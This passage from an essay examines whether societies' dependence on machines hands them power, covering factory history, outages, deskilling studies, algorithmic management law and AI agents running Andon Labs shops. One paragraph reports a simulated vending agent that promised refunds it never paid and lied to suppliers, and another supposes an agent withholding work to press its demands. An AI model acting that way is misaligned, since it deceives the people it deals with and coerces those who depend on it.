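One of the changes is the abolition of respirators, the masks that let people visit the surface. Few people object, because most don't want to go there. Years later, the music develops faults and the bathwater begins to stink. People complain, then get used to it. When the beds fail to appear, some suspect that a person is tampering with the Machine to make himself king. The committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. As the air and light fail, people scream for the abolished respirators.

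The Machine coerces people. Its repair equipment drags one character back from the surface, and people who seriously disobey are expelled into air that almost everyone believes is deadly. But the story contains no sign that the Machine wants anything, and its final breakdown serves nobody's purpose. Forster's people have lost control without handing it to anyone. The story isn't evidence that real societies would behave like this, but it shows that complete dependence on a machine is conceivable without a ruler.

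### When dependence does give power

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party's power over another, meaning how much of the other's resistance it could overcome, equals the other's dependence on it. A party is more dependent the more it wants something the other controls, and the harder that thing is to get elsewhere. This helps explain why a town with a single employer fears that employer. But Emerson was writing about people and groups, who want things from one another. A village may depend on its wheat more than on any employer, yet the wheat has no power over the villagers in Emerson's sense, because it makes no demands for them to resist.

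Dependence gives power to a party that can threaten to withhold what people need. To do this, the party must be able to vary the supply according to how people behave. People depend on harvests, but a harvest has no such power because it can fail whether or not they obey. Butler's treatise comes closest to identifying a threat when it says that engines serve only on condition that people serve them. A locomotive without water will stop or burst its boiler, but physics fixes that requirement, and the engine cannot increase it when its crew has no other way home.

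The owner of a machine can threaten to withhold it from people who depend on it, though the machine itself has no stake in the outcome. In January 2009 Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, cut off supplies through Ukraine in a dispute over prices and debts, and parts of south-eastern Europe went without Russian gas for about two weeks. Workers who tend machines can make threats as well. In 1912 a national strike by coal miners, whom Butler's treatise lists among the engines' servants, pushed the British government into passing a minimum wage law for them. Tending the engines gave the miners power over everyone who needed coal, though this kind of power weakens as machines need fewer attendants.

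An AI agent with its own aims and the ability to stop work until people met its demands could make a literal threat. Its power would come partly from people's dependence on it, but that dependence would not have given it its aims.

Dependence can also give power when leaving is so expensive that the right to leave is of little practical use. Suppose a hospital keeps its records in one company's software. A rival would charge £1 million a year for the same service, but moving the records would cost £10 million. Over a five-year contract, the current supplier can charge almost £3 million a year and still be cheaper than switching. Although the hospital is legally free to leave, the supplier can charge it nearly £2 million a year more than the rival would.

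If the supplier goes bankrupt and the software keeps running but nobody can alter it, the hospital is as stuck as before. It may have to arrange its wards around the program's oddities, though nobody profits from this. High exit costs can therefore trap people with a machine that has no aims and no owner able to exploit them. Such a trap may be irreversible, but that alone does not put the machine in control.

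### Two failures

Breakdowns give some idea of how much societies depend on particular machines and how fast societies recover when those machines fail. On 19 July 2024 the American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Insurance Journal (2024) reported Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The failure nevertheless grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut customers off from banking and healthcare services, because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

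Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that had already crashed. Staff had to repair each one by hand unless they could automate the fix, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. By 24 July, the number of Windows computers online with CrowdStrike's software was more than 97% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The figure reached about 99% on 29 July and normally varies by about 1% from week to week, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). These percentages include many computers that never crashed, so they make the repair of the crashed ones look somewhat faster than it was.

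The Iberian blackout was larger but shorter. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people, lost almost all their electricity. Spain's government said the country had lost 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, about 60% of what it was using. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, later described a cascade in which high voltage tripped generators off the grid, which pushed the voltage higher. Trains stopped, phone networks failed, and Spanish authorities linked several deaths to the power cut. Operators restarted the grid using hydroelectric stations and connections to France and Morocco. They restored the transmission network in Portugal after roughly 12 hours and in Spain after roughly 15.

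Millions of people depended on these machines. But neither the software nor the grid gained anything from its failure or made anyone obey it, and people diagnosed and fixed the faults. Both cases are therefore evidence against the idea that depending on machines puts them in charge, at least when the machines have no aims.

The outages are weaker evidence that people could go back to living without the machines. In both, recovery meant getting the machines running again, and hospitals relied on other machines, such as diesel generators, until then. Spain's blackout did not test whether the country could run without electricity for a year. The repairs also depended on engineers who still knew how to restart a dead grid or a crashed computer, whereas the society in Forster's story fell apart because it no longer had such people.

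### Does the ability to go back decay?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) tested whether experienced doctors lose skill after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. The study covered four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI to highlight suspected growths on the screen. The doctors then did some examinations with AI and some without.

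The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

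That is a large effect for three months, and lost skill may not explain all of it. The study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. Counting the examinations with AI, the centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or more tired. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the rate before AI arrived. Since AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. The study also does not show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI. The drop is a real warning sign, but I would not put much weight on its exact size.

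In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or working out the next navigational step. The study was small and took place in a simulator, but judgement had suffered more than handling, which casts some doubt on the expectation that people will take decisions back from machines.

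Both studies measure people who had learned the skill before they relied on the machine. A society can also lose a skill without anyone getting worse at it, by not training replacements.

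## When a machine directs workers, who is giving the orders?

A machine can set the pace of someone's work from its first day in use, while a society takes years to lose its skills. The Scottish chemist Andrew Ure, an admirer of the early cotton mills, gave two slightly inconsistent descriptions of the factory in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). In one, it is a body of workers, adult and young, who skilfully tend a system of machines. In the other, it is "a vast automaton, composed of various mechanical and intellectual organs", in which the workers are the intellectual organs and all the organs are subordinate to a force that regulates itself.

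### The factory and its owner

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx compared two descriptions of the factory. In the first, workers are the subject and the machinery they tend is their object. In the second, the factory is an automaton in which the machinery is the subject and the workers are merely its conscious parts. Marx thought the first description fits any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits only its use by capital, as in the factories of his day.

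Marx's distinction implies that large machines do not subordinate people by their nature, because they would not do so in a mill that the workers owned together. Those workers could vote to slow the engine, while hired hands who tried to slow it would lose their jobs. *Chapter 15*, a study guide to this part of *Capital*, uses the washing machine as a modern example. At home, whoever loads the machine decides when to run it, but in a commercial laundry the same machine can set the pace for an attendant who has no say over the number of loads.

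Marx also says that in all capitalist production it is "the instruments of labour that employ the workman", and that the factory only made this visible. A weaver working at a merchant's handloom was already in that position, without an engine. A mill's engine sets how fast the threads move from moment to moment. The owner can change that speed, lengthen the working day, switch to another cloth or sell the building, none of which the engine can do. Chin and colleagues hold that control requires the ability to set and reset goals, so by their account the engine only transmits the owner's orders.

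The owner's freedom has limits too. Marx believed that competition forces mill owners to run long hours, since an owner who slowed the engine when competitors didn't might go bankrupt. An owner can therefore have firm control over the workers and much less over the mill's future, but the control the owner lacks does not pass to the engine.

### Machines that managers chose in order to command

Ure openly said that owners sometimes bought machines to win disputes with their workers. Skilled spinners in Lancashire could stop a mill by striking, so the owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning machine that needed less skill, and he patented the self-acting mule in 1825. Ure celebrated it as proof that owners could use science to make workers docile. But the men who operated the new mules kept a strong union for generations.

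The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984), found a similar motive in the automation of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, engineers had several ways to automate them. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the tool's movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office described the part in numbers, and the machine followed the numbers. Numerical control became the standard, and Noble argues that firms rejected equally promising methods because those methods left skilled workers in control of production.

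Part of Noble's evidence concerns General Electric, which had developed record-playback. In 1946 the company had the largest strike in its history, in a dispute that involved replacing machinists with less skilled workers. According to Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*, managers considered record-playback defective because it still needed a machinist to make the recording. Numerical control was not clearly economical. The American military spent $62 million developing it, and small private firms could not afford the machines.

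Noble's critics reply that cost and precision explain the choice. Record-playback can repeat only what a machinist has already done, and aircraft makers wanted wing parts with continuously changing curves that no machinist could cut accurately by hand. Correcting a number on a tape is also cheaper than recording a part again. The reference publisher EBSCO cites both the technical problem of automating general-purpose tools and managers' wish for more direct control. A specialist in numerical control wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument "just does not work" for the tool and die trade. The objection is plausible for small shops, where the owner often works alongside the machinists and has little to gain from weakening them.

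The need for precision explains why the Air Force paid for numerical control, but not why firms with simpler parts to cut dropped record-playback. Cost is a much better explanation for the spread of numerical control after computers became cheap than for its adoption in the 1950s. The wish to control machinists was probably one of several causes, and it is hard to judge how much it mattered. Noble's Norwegian case matters more for the question of who gives the orders. Workers in Norway had legal rights over the introduction of new technology, and at a state-owned arms factory in Kongsberg, machinists edited the programs themselves on the shop floor. The machines were of the same type as in America, but the people who ran them kept more of the control.

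### A warehouse rule, step by step

Software can now do much of what a foreman did. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or dismiss workers. A hypothetical warehouse, where 200 pickers fetch goods from shelves, shows how these tasks fit together.

Each picker carries a scanner, which assigns tasks by displaying the next shelf and item, and records every item and the time of every scan. The software uses these records to calculate how many items each person picks per hour. It then sets a target, which in this warehouse is 80% of the week's median rate (the rate that half the pickers exceed). At the end of the week, the software issues a warning to anyone below the target. Three warnings in two months put a picker on a list for dismissal.

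Suppose Maria picks 90 items an hour and meets her target. Her colleagues, worried about the target, speed up by a fifth. The median rises to 120 and the target to 96, so Maria gets a warning although she works as fast as before. Nobody chose the number 96, and to Maria it may well seem that the machine raised the target.

But somebody chose the formula, and Maria cannot change it. Her supervisor can cancel a warning after a conveyor breaks down but cannot change the 80% figure. The operations department at head office can change that figure for every warehouse in the chain, or replace the whole formula with a fixed target of 80 items. The owners can buy different software, and a legislature can forbid targets of this kind. The power to change the rule therefore belongs to people, most of whom have never met Maria.

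Real employers use relative standards too. In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the fine, saying it had no fixed quotas and judged each person against the performance of the whole site. The company still sets such a standard, even though workers may have no number to aim at.

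Delivery and ride-hailing apps often direct workers without giving them orders. Workers in several countries described bonuses, ratings and other pressures that pushed them to accept unsafe jobs, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Some spent 30 to 50% of their working hours waiting unpaid for jobs. A courier who rides through a storm because the app raised the bonus seems to have volunteered, even though the company designed the bonus. It would be easier to assign blame if a foreman had told the courier to ride.

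### How many workers have such a manager?

The most detailed figures come from employers. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management broadly, as any software that wholly or partly automates tasks that human managers traditionally did. The survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries (TUAC, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, 2025). It asked about fifteen uses of such software. Four involve giving instructions, such as allocating shifts. Seven involve monitoring workers, for instance by tracking their speed, location or tone of voice. The other four involve evaluating workers, which includes setting targets and punishing poor performance.

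In the United States, 90% of the managers reported at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the European countries and 40% in Japan, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). As with the Census count of firms that use AI, very limited use is enough to be counted, such as one program that drafts the holiday rota. The figures also don't measure how many workers take instructions from these tools.

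*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* draws on a survey from 2024 and 2025 that represents the working-age population of all 27 EU states. In the survey, over 90% of workers use digital devices and about a third use AI for their work. Most workers in the EU therefore already leave records that management software could use, though using a chatbot is very different from being supervised by one.

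Platform workers, who get their jobs through apps, are closer to Maria's position. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reported in November 2026 that over 40% of them experience intrusive surveillance, little autonomy and game-like scoring of tasks, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Elsewhere, people may not know that software is rating them, which makes it hard to contest the rules it applies. In UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, a union survey mainly of European telecoms and computing staff, 34% did not know whether their workplace had such tools, though the respondents do not represent all workers.

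### When nobody can state the rule

Head office could explain Maria's target in one sentence. Other systems learn their rules from data, and this makes the question of command harder.

Suppose the same chain wants to predict which new pickers will turn out badly. It gives a program the records of 10,000 former pickers, which show their scanning speeds, pauses and shift times, and whether a supervisor dismissed them. The program adjusts thousands of numerical weights until its scores match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. It then gives a new picker a score of 0.83, and the chain dismisses everyone above 0.8. The scoring rule consists of these weights, and a manager could not work out from reading them why this picker scored 0.83 and another 0.79.

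*Algorithmic management in the workplace* reports that managers mention unclear accountability and tools whose logic they cannot easily follow, although many also think the tools improve their decisions.

People who cannot state a rule may still be able to change it. People at the chain decided to predict dismissals, chose which records to use and set the threshold at 0.8. They could change the threshold, retrain the program or delete it tomorrow. Firms have long relied on judgement that nobody could put into words, such as an experienced foreman's sense of which recruits will last. But others can at least question a foreman and dispute the reasons he gives, good or bad.

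Managers lose the ability to check whether the rule serves their purpose. The program learned to predict whom supervisors dismissed, which is not quite the same as who worked badly. If past supervisors disliked people who took long toilet breaks, the program will mark down such people, including pregnant women and people with bowel disease, and the chain may never find out. Head office can then still change the rule, but it doesn't know enough to change it well. Its control is weaker, but the program has not gained any, because it has no stake in who gets dismissed.

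### Businesses that AI agents run

An AI agent can also write the rules. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tested this by having AI agents manage businesses. In Project Vend, run with the AI company Anthropic from 2025, Anthropic's model Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. It gave generous discounts, sold metal cubes below cost, and lost money in its first trial. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* that an agent in a simulated vending business promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

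Andon's later businesses have employees. At Andon Café, which opened in Stockholm in April 2026, the baristas' manager is Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini model. Brooks reports that Andon told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for any tools it needed. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits, advertised jobs and opened accounts with wholesalers. One barista got his job after a half-hour interview with Mona, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*.

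Many of Mona's purchases made no sense. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Some days it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon says the model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so it loses access to earlier orders. Willison (2026) writes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. He objects to the experiment because it involved people who had not agreed to take part: suppliers who received Mona's emergency emails, and police officers who received its drawing of a street it had never seen.

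For the staff, Mona is a boss in the ordinary sense. The barista Nova News describes thinks his pay is good, but he gets messages at all hours of the night. Mona also forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for supplies himself. Andon says it would have stepped in if the pay had been low.

By 11 May, less than $5,000 remained of the café's budget of over $21,000, though much of the money went on setting up. In November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

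Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, manages Andon's shop in San Francisco. Andon gave it $100,000, a company credit card and a three-year lease, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, describes dozens of decisions a day about prices, orders and staff schedules, most made without human input. Luna reports broken tools to "the Board" and consults it when unsure about strategy. After five months, the shop's balance had fallen to $61,186, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026).

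In August 2026 Andon announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and claimed this was the first known case of an AI boss firing a person. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so the lateness went on for months. Andon's staff eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended a formal warning. It agreed to dismissal after the staff told it about earlier warnings and prompted it further, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at Andon then reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

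Luna would probably have let the employee stay if nobody had prompted it, and Andon could have refused Luna's advice. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said the lab would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical (The Free Press Journal, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). It seems more accurate to say that Andon dismissed the employee, on advice it had sought and under a rule a machine had written.

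Luna's attendance policy is still new in one respect, because no person wrote it, whereas head office wrote the formula in Maria's warehouse. Luna and Mona direct workers and make many of the decisions, which are two of the four roles a machine can have. Andon set the aim, a profitable shop or café, as well as the budget, and chose the model. According to Fortune (2026), Andon is also the legal employer of the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, so nobody's living depends on Luna's judgement alone.

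These trials are weak evidence of how AI agents will manage people, because they are few and small and Andon gains from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. An employee quoted in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* called the job the easiest he had ever had, because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". An agent with a better memory would be a stricter boss, and perhaps a more profitable one. Andon could still replace it, but might have less reason to.

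### What the law requires

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive treats direction by software as direction by a company. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is its employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), those facts include the use of automated monitoring and decision-making, and they count whatever the contract says. A company therefore cannot avoid an employer's duties on the grounds that no human manager gave a worker orders.

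The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how their systems monitor and evaluate people. Workers gain the right to contest significant decisions and have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or track them off duty.

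Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing these rules into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and that about ten states had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight governments, including Germany's, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late states to court, and the court can fine them. But a directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers cannot yet rely on the new rights against the platforms they work for.

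California chose a narrower rule. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use the result if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading. The Act does not define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to decide what it means.

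Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and it included independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new Act leaves contractors out, so couriers classed as contractors in California lack its protection even though apps direct much of their work. In Europe, an ordinary warehouse picker generally falls outside the directive because the warehouse is not a platform.

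If Maria worked in California, her employer could not dismiss her on the third warning alone after July 2027. Somebody would have to review her records, and might see that her speed had never changed. But she would still have missed the target, so the reviewer could truthfully confirm the result and dismiss her. The Act regulates the penalty but lets her employer set the 80% formula. It also would not give her the reasoning behind a learned score like 0.83, since employees can ask only for a description of their own data that the system used. A named person would at least be responsible for the decision, though how much that protects her depends on whether the reviewer does more than sign it.

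## Can technology govern a society without any machine having aims?

Head office could scrap Maria's target tomorrow, but a rival chain that kept a similar one might then fill orders more cheaply and take its customers. The people who wrote the rule may therefore feel they have no real choice. Several twentieth-century writers took such constraints as a sign that technical development follows its own course and society adapts to it, a view known as the autonomous technology thesis. Pointing out that looms and engines have no aims does not refute this thesis, because it does not require machines to have any.

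### The one best way

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the thesis its most sweeping form in *The Technological Society* (1954). His subject is "technique", which he defines as "the totality of methods, rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity at a given stage of development (quoted in *Ellul and Technique*). Technique includes machines, but also filing systems, advertising campaigns and athletes' training schedules.

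Ellul argues that once people can measure methods against each other, choosing between them becomes a formality. He compares it to asking whether 3 or 4 is larger, where a person can work out the answer but cannot choose it.

One of his examples is the American engineer Frank Gilbreth, who searched for the "one best way" to do any job. Gilbreth studied bricklayers and cut the movements needed for each brick from 18 to about five. According to his contemporary Frederick Taylor, output rose from 120 bricks an hour to 350. A job of 42,000 bricks would then take 120 hours instead of 350. A builder can keep using the old method, but he has to pay for 230 extra hours on each such job, and customers who compare prices will probably go elsewhere.

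Ellul thought that technique had once lacked this power. In earlier societies, he says, guilds restricted tools, methods spread slowly from one place to another, and people would rather consume little than work hard. Then the French revolutionary state took up technique to gain power, and the bourgeoisie took it up to make a profit. Workers were still demanding the suppression of machinery in 1848. Ellul says they came to support it after Marx taught them to blame the masters rather than the machines, and after shorter hours and better housing began to reach them. By 1914 almost every group wanted what better methods could provide, and few people still opposed them.

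In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) refuses to treat technologies as persons. He dismisses as myth the future in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*, where a computer rules a city. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, recounts that the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong complained, at a conference that discussed an earlier essay of Ellul's, that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". That complaint is not quite fair to Ellul's later work.

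A better objection is that a method is efficient only relative to an aim. Ellul himself quotes a description of the New England "bee", a gathering of neighbours whose shared work was little more than an excuse to meet. Hired labourers might have finished the work sooner, but hiring them would not have brought the neighbours together. Ellul could reply that friendship is harder to count than bricks per hour, so people who compare methods tend to drop the aims they cannot measure. People do have this habit, but they can notice and resist it, so it does not compel them as arithmetic would.

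### A machine made of people

In *The First Megamachine*, the American historian Lewis Mumford argues that the first large machine was made of people. He thinks the gangs that built the Great Pyramid exactly fit a standard nineteenth-century definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that transmits motion and does work under human control. The gangs had levers, ramps and sledges, and he estimates that their 100,000 workers supplied about 10,000 horsepower. Archaeologists now tend to favour a workforce of 20,000 to 30,000, which would have supplied 2,000 to 3,000 horsepower.

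The king gave the orders. Priests kept the knowledge of astronomy and measurement to themselves, and a bureaucracy of scribes and overseers passed the orders down without altering them. The arrangement lasted only as long as people accepted the king's authority.

A man hauling stone may have found this organisation as impersonal as any cotton mill, but it had a ruler, who had chosen to have a tomb. The pyramid is therefore good evidence that a society can treat people as machine parts without advanced machines, but not that such a system runs itself. A later book, *The Myth of the Machine* (Mumford, 1970), traces every component of the modern megamachine to the ancient one and describes military conscription as a revival of it. Mumford was not a fatalist, however, and wanted people to take charge of processes that had long worked without anyone thinking about them.

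### Ends that follow the means

The political theorist Langdon Winner points out in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that a large technical system, such as a railway or a power grid, works only if it has trained staff, spare parts, steady demand and suitable laws. People who want the system have to provide these conditions, and then often adjust their goals to suit it. Winner calls this adjustment reverse adaptation.

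French nuclear power illustrates both points. In 1974, after the oil price shock, the government committed to a large programme of reactors. Reactors need guarded fuel, specialist operators and somewhere to keep dangerous waste for a very long time. They are also expensive to build and cheap to run, so they pay best when they run most of the time. The programme began as a way to meet demand for electricity, but the state electricity company came to promote electric heating, which helped to create more demand. The case is mixed, because electric heating also served the government's original aim of reducing the use of oil.

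Winner also thought that some systems favour particular kinds of politics. Nuclear power needs central management and strict security, whereas communities can run solar panels and wind turbines themselves. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, summarised his argument this way in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

These requirements apply only to a society that wants to keep the system. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 and no longer has to find operators for them, although it still has to guard the waste. Giving up a system can be expensive and slow, as it was for the hospital that wanted to leave its software supplier. But the expense comes from past investment and is weak evidence that technology as a whole follows its own course.

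### Heilbroner's moderate version

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, asks how much of this is true. He separates the order in which technologies appear from their effect on society.

Heilbroner thinks technologies appear in a roughly fixed order. He points out that inventors often make the same discovery independently, most advances are small, and scientists can usually predict in outline what will become possible. Inventors are limited both by what is known and by the skill of surrounding industries. Hero of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders with accurately fitting pistons, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to get them even in the eighteenth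 century. Heilbroner admits that this evidence makes his view plausible but does not prove it.

A steam-mill needs workers who come to one place and keep to the machinery's hours, and managers to coordinate them, but it does not need private owners. The Soviet Union had similar factories and no capitalists, so Heilbroner suggests that Marx should have written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. The hand-mill fits Marx's saying even less well. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites the historian Marc Bloch's evidence that feudal lords tried to choose the type of mill themselves, suppressing hand-mills because central water-mills made it easier to collect dues.

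Heilbroner calls his position soft determinism and limits it to certain societies. Some societies put little effort into inventing machines for production, and others leave their inventions unused. The system of interchangeable parts failed in France and England, then succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Slavery, by contrast, generally seems to have discouraged the use of machinery.

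Several features of Western market societies since about 1700 have made technology look like an independent force. Private property and markets reward people who find cheaper ways to produce things. Successful inventions then spread from firm to firm through prices, without anyone deciding that society should have them. A belief in leaving markets alone discouraged governments from softening the effects, and organised science kept supplying new possibilities. Heilbroner extends the argument to socialist economies that try to maximise production or minimise cost. He therefore calls determinism a problem of "high capitalism and low socialism", a period when technical change is fast but the institutions that might guide it are still crude. On his account, much stronger public control could end that period.

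### Who settled the design of the bicycle?

From the 1980s, many historians and sociologists rejected even this much determinism. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the alternative in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), using the bicycle as their main example. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s had its pedals fixed to the front wheel, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Athletic young men liked its speed and even its danger. Women, who were expected to ride in long skirts, and older men saw it as unsafe because it might throw them on their heads.

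Different groups disagreed about what problem a better bicycle should solve, and makers tried many designs. The low bicycle with a chain to the back wheel took about 19 years, from 1879 to 1898, to become the standard. People also disagreed about the air-filled tyre. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which didn't bother racing cyclists, and many people thought it looked ridiculous. Racers came to want air tyres when riders using them began to win races.

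Pinch and Bijker conclude that a design wins when the groups that matter come to see their problems as solved, and that its success can't be explained just by saying it worked better. This is convincing for the shape of the frame, but less so for the tyre. People had decided that speed mattered, but after those races, competition left a cyclist who wanted to win with about as little choice as Ellul's builder.

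*Technological inevitability* (2008) gives the Betamax video recorder as an example of a technology that never reached full development. But Betamax lost to VHS, another video recorder that did much the same job. Its failure shows that the winning format was not inevitable, but it doesn't show whether home video recording was.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues in *Questioning Technology* (1999) that people can use politics to change a design after it has become standard. In one of his cases, boilers on American steamboats exploded for decades, killing many passengers, until Congress imposed effective safety rules in 1852 and builders switched to stronger boilers. Feenberg observes that later engineers did not regard these as inefficient versions of the old ones, because they had come to see safety as part of a boiler's purpose. A single owner who paid for a stronger boiler would have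 had higher costs than his competitors, but the law raised costs for all of them.

### Competition and the open door

The historian Lynn White wrote in 1962 that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to go through it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the same image to argue against deterministic forecasts about AI. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He first described this mechanism in 2015, as a way to reconcile the two schools.

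Dafoe noticed that scholars who study a few people closely usually conclude that people shape technology, while those who study centuries usually conclude that technology shapes people. He thinks both can be right about what they study. Someone who explains the ripples on a bay by wind and thrown stones can be right about the ripples, but would be wrong to deny that the Moon raises the tide. A town or firm can turn down an effective technology, but if other groups adopt it and gain money or military strength, the one that refused eventually has to adopt it too or fall behind. Over a long enough period, the technology spreads even though every group had a choice at the start.

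Dafoe's main case is Japan, where guns were common in the civil wars of the sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control and, by his account, paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the country had forgotten how to make them. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and a new government set out to learn Western industry.

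The word "forgotten" is an exaggeration, since Japan had let its weapons fall behind more than it had lost them. Japanese domains kept stocks of firearms throughout the period, and a historian interviewed by Meiji at 150 (2017) says that specialists in several provinces could already make advanced cannon when Perry came. The case still fits Dafoe's argument. The shoguns could neglect guns for two centuries because they had defeated their rivals at home, the sea made invasion difficult, and no foreign power tried hard to force its way in. The policy ended when stronger ships arrived.

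Dafoe also cites Britain's electricity supply, which local companies and councils ran in many small systems that suited a tradition of local government. He says Britain kept them until the costs became excessive around the Second World War. But Parliament had legislated for a national grid in 1926, so economic pressure had moved Britain much of the way towards a national system well before that war.

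Milner and Solstad ran a larger test in *Technological Change and the International System*, examining the adoption of technologies across countries over about two centuries. They find that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states, as Dafoe's mechanism predicts, and they attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. However, the world has only one international system at a time, so it is difficult to rule out the effects of other things that change with it, such as trade. Bertram had earlier made a similar argument in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, that better technology makes a society more likely, though not certain, to survive a conflict.

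### Two firms that would both rather refuse

An example shows how everybody can adopt something that nobody wanted. Suppose two parcel companies, Northern and Southern, share a market and employ human dispatchers. Each could buy software that plans routes and sets targets for drivers. If only one buys it, that company can cut prices and take customers from the other. If both buy it, prices fall and both pay for the software, but neither gains customers. The table gives yearly profits in millions of pounds, with Northern's first.

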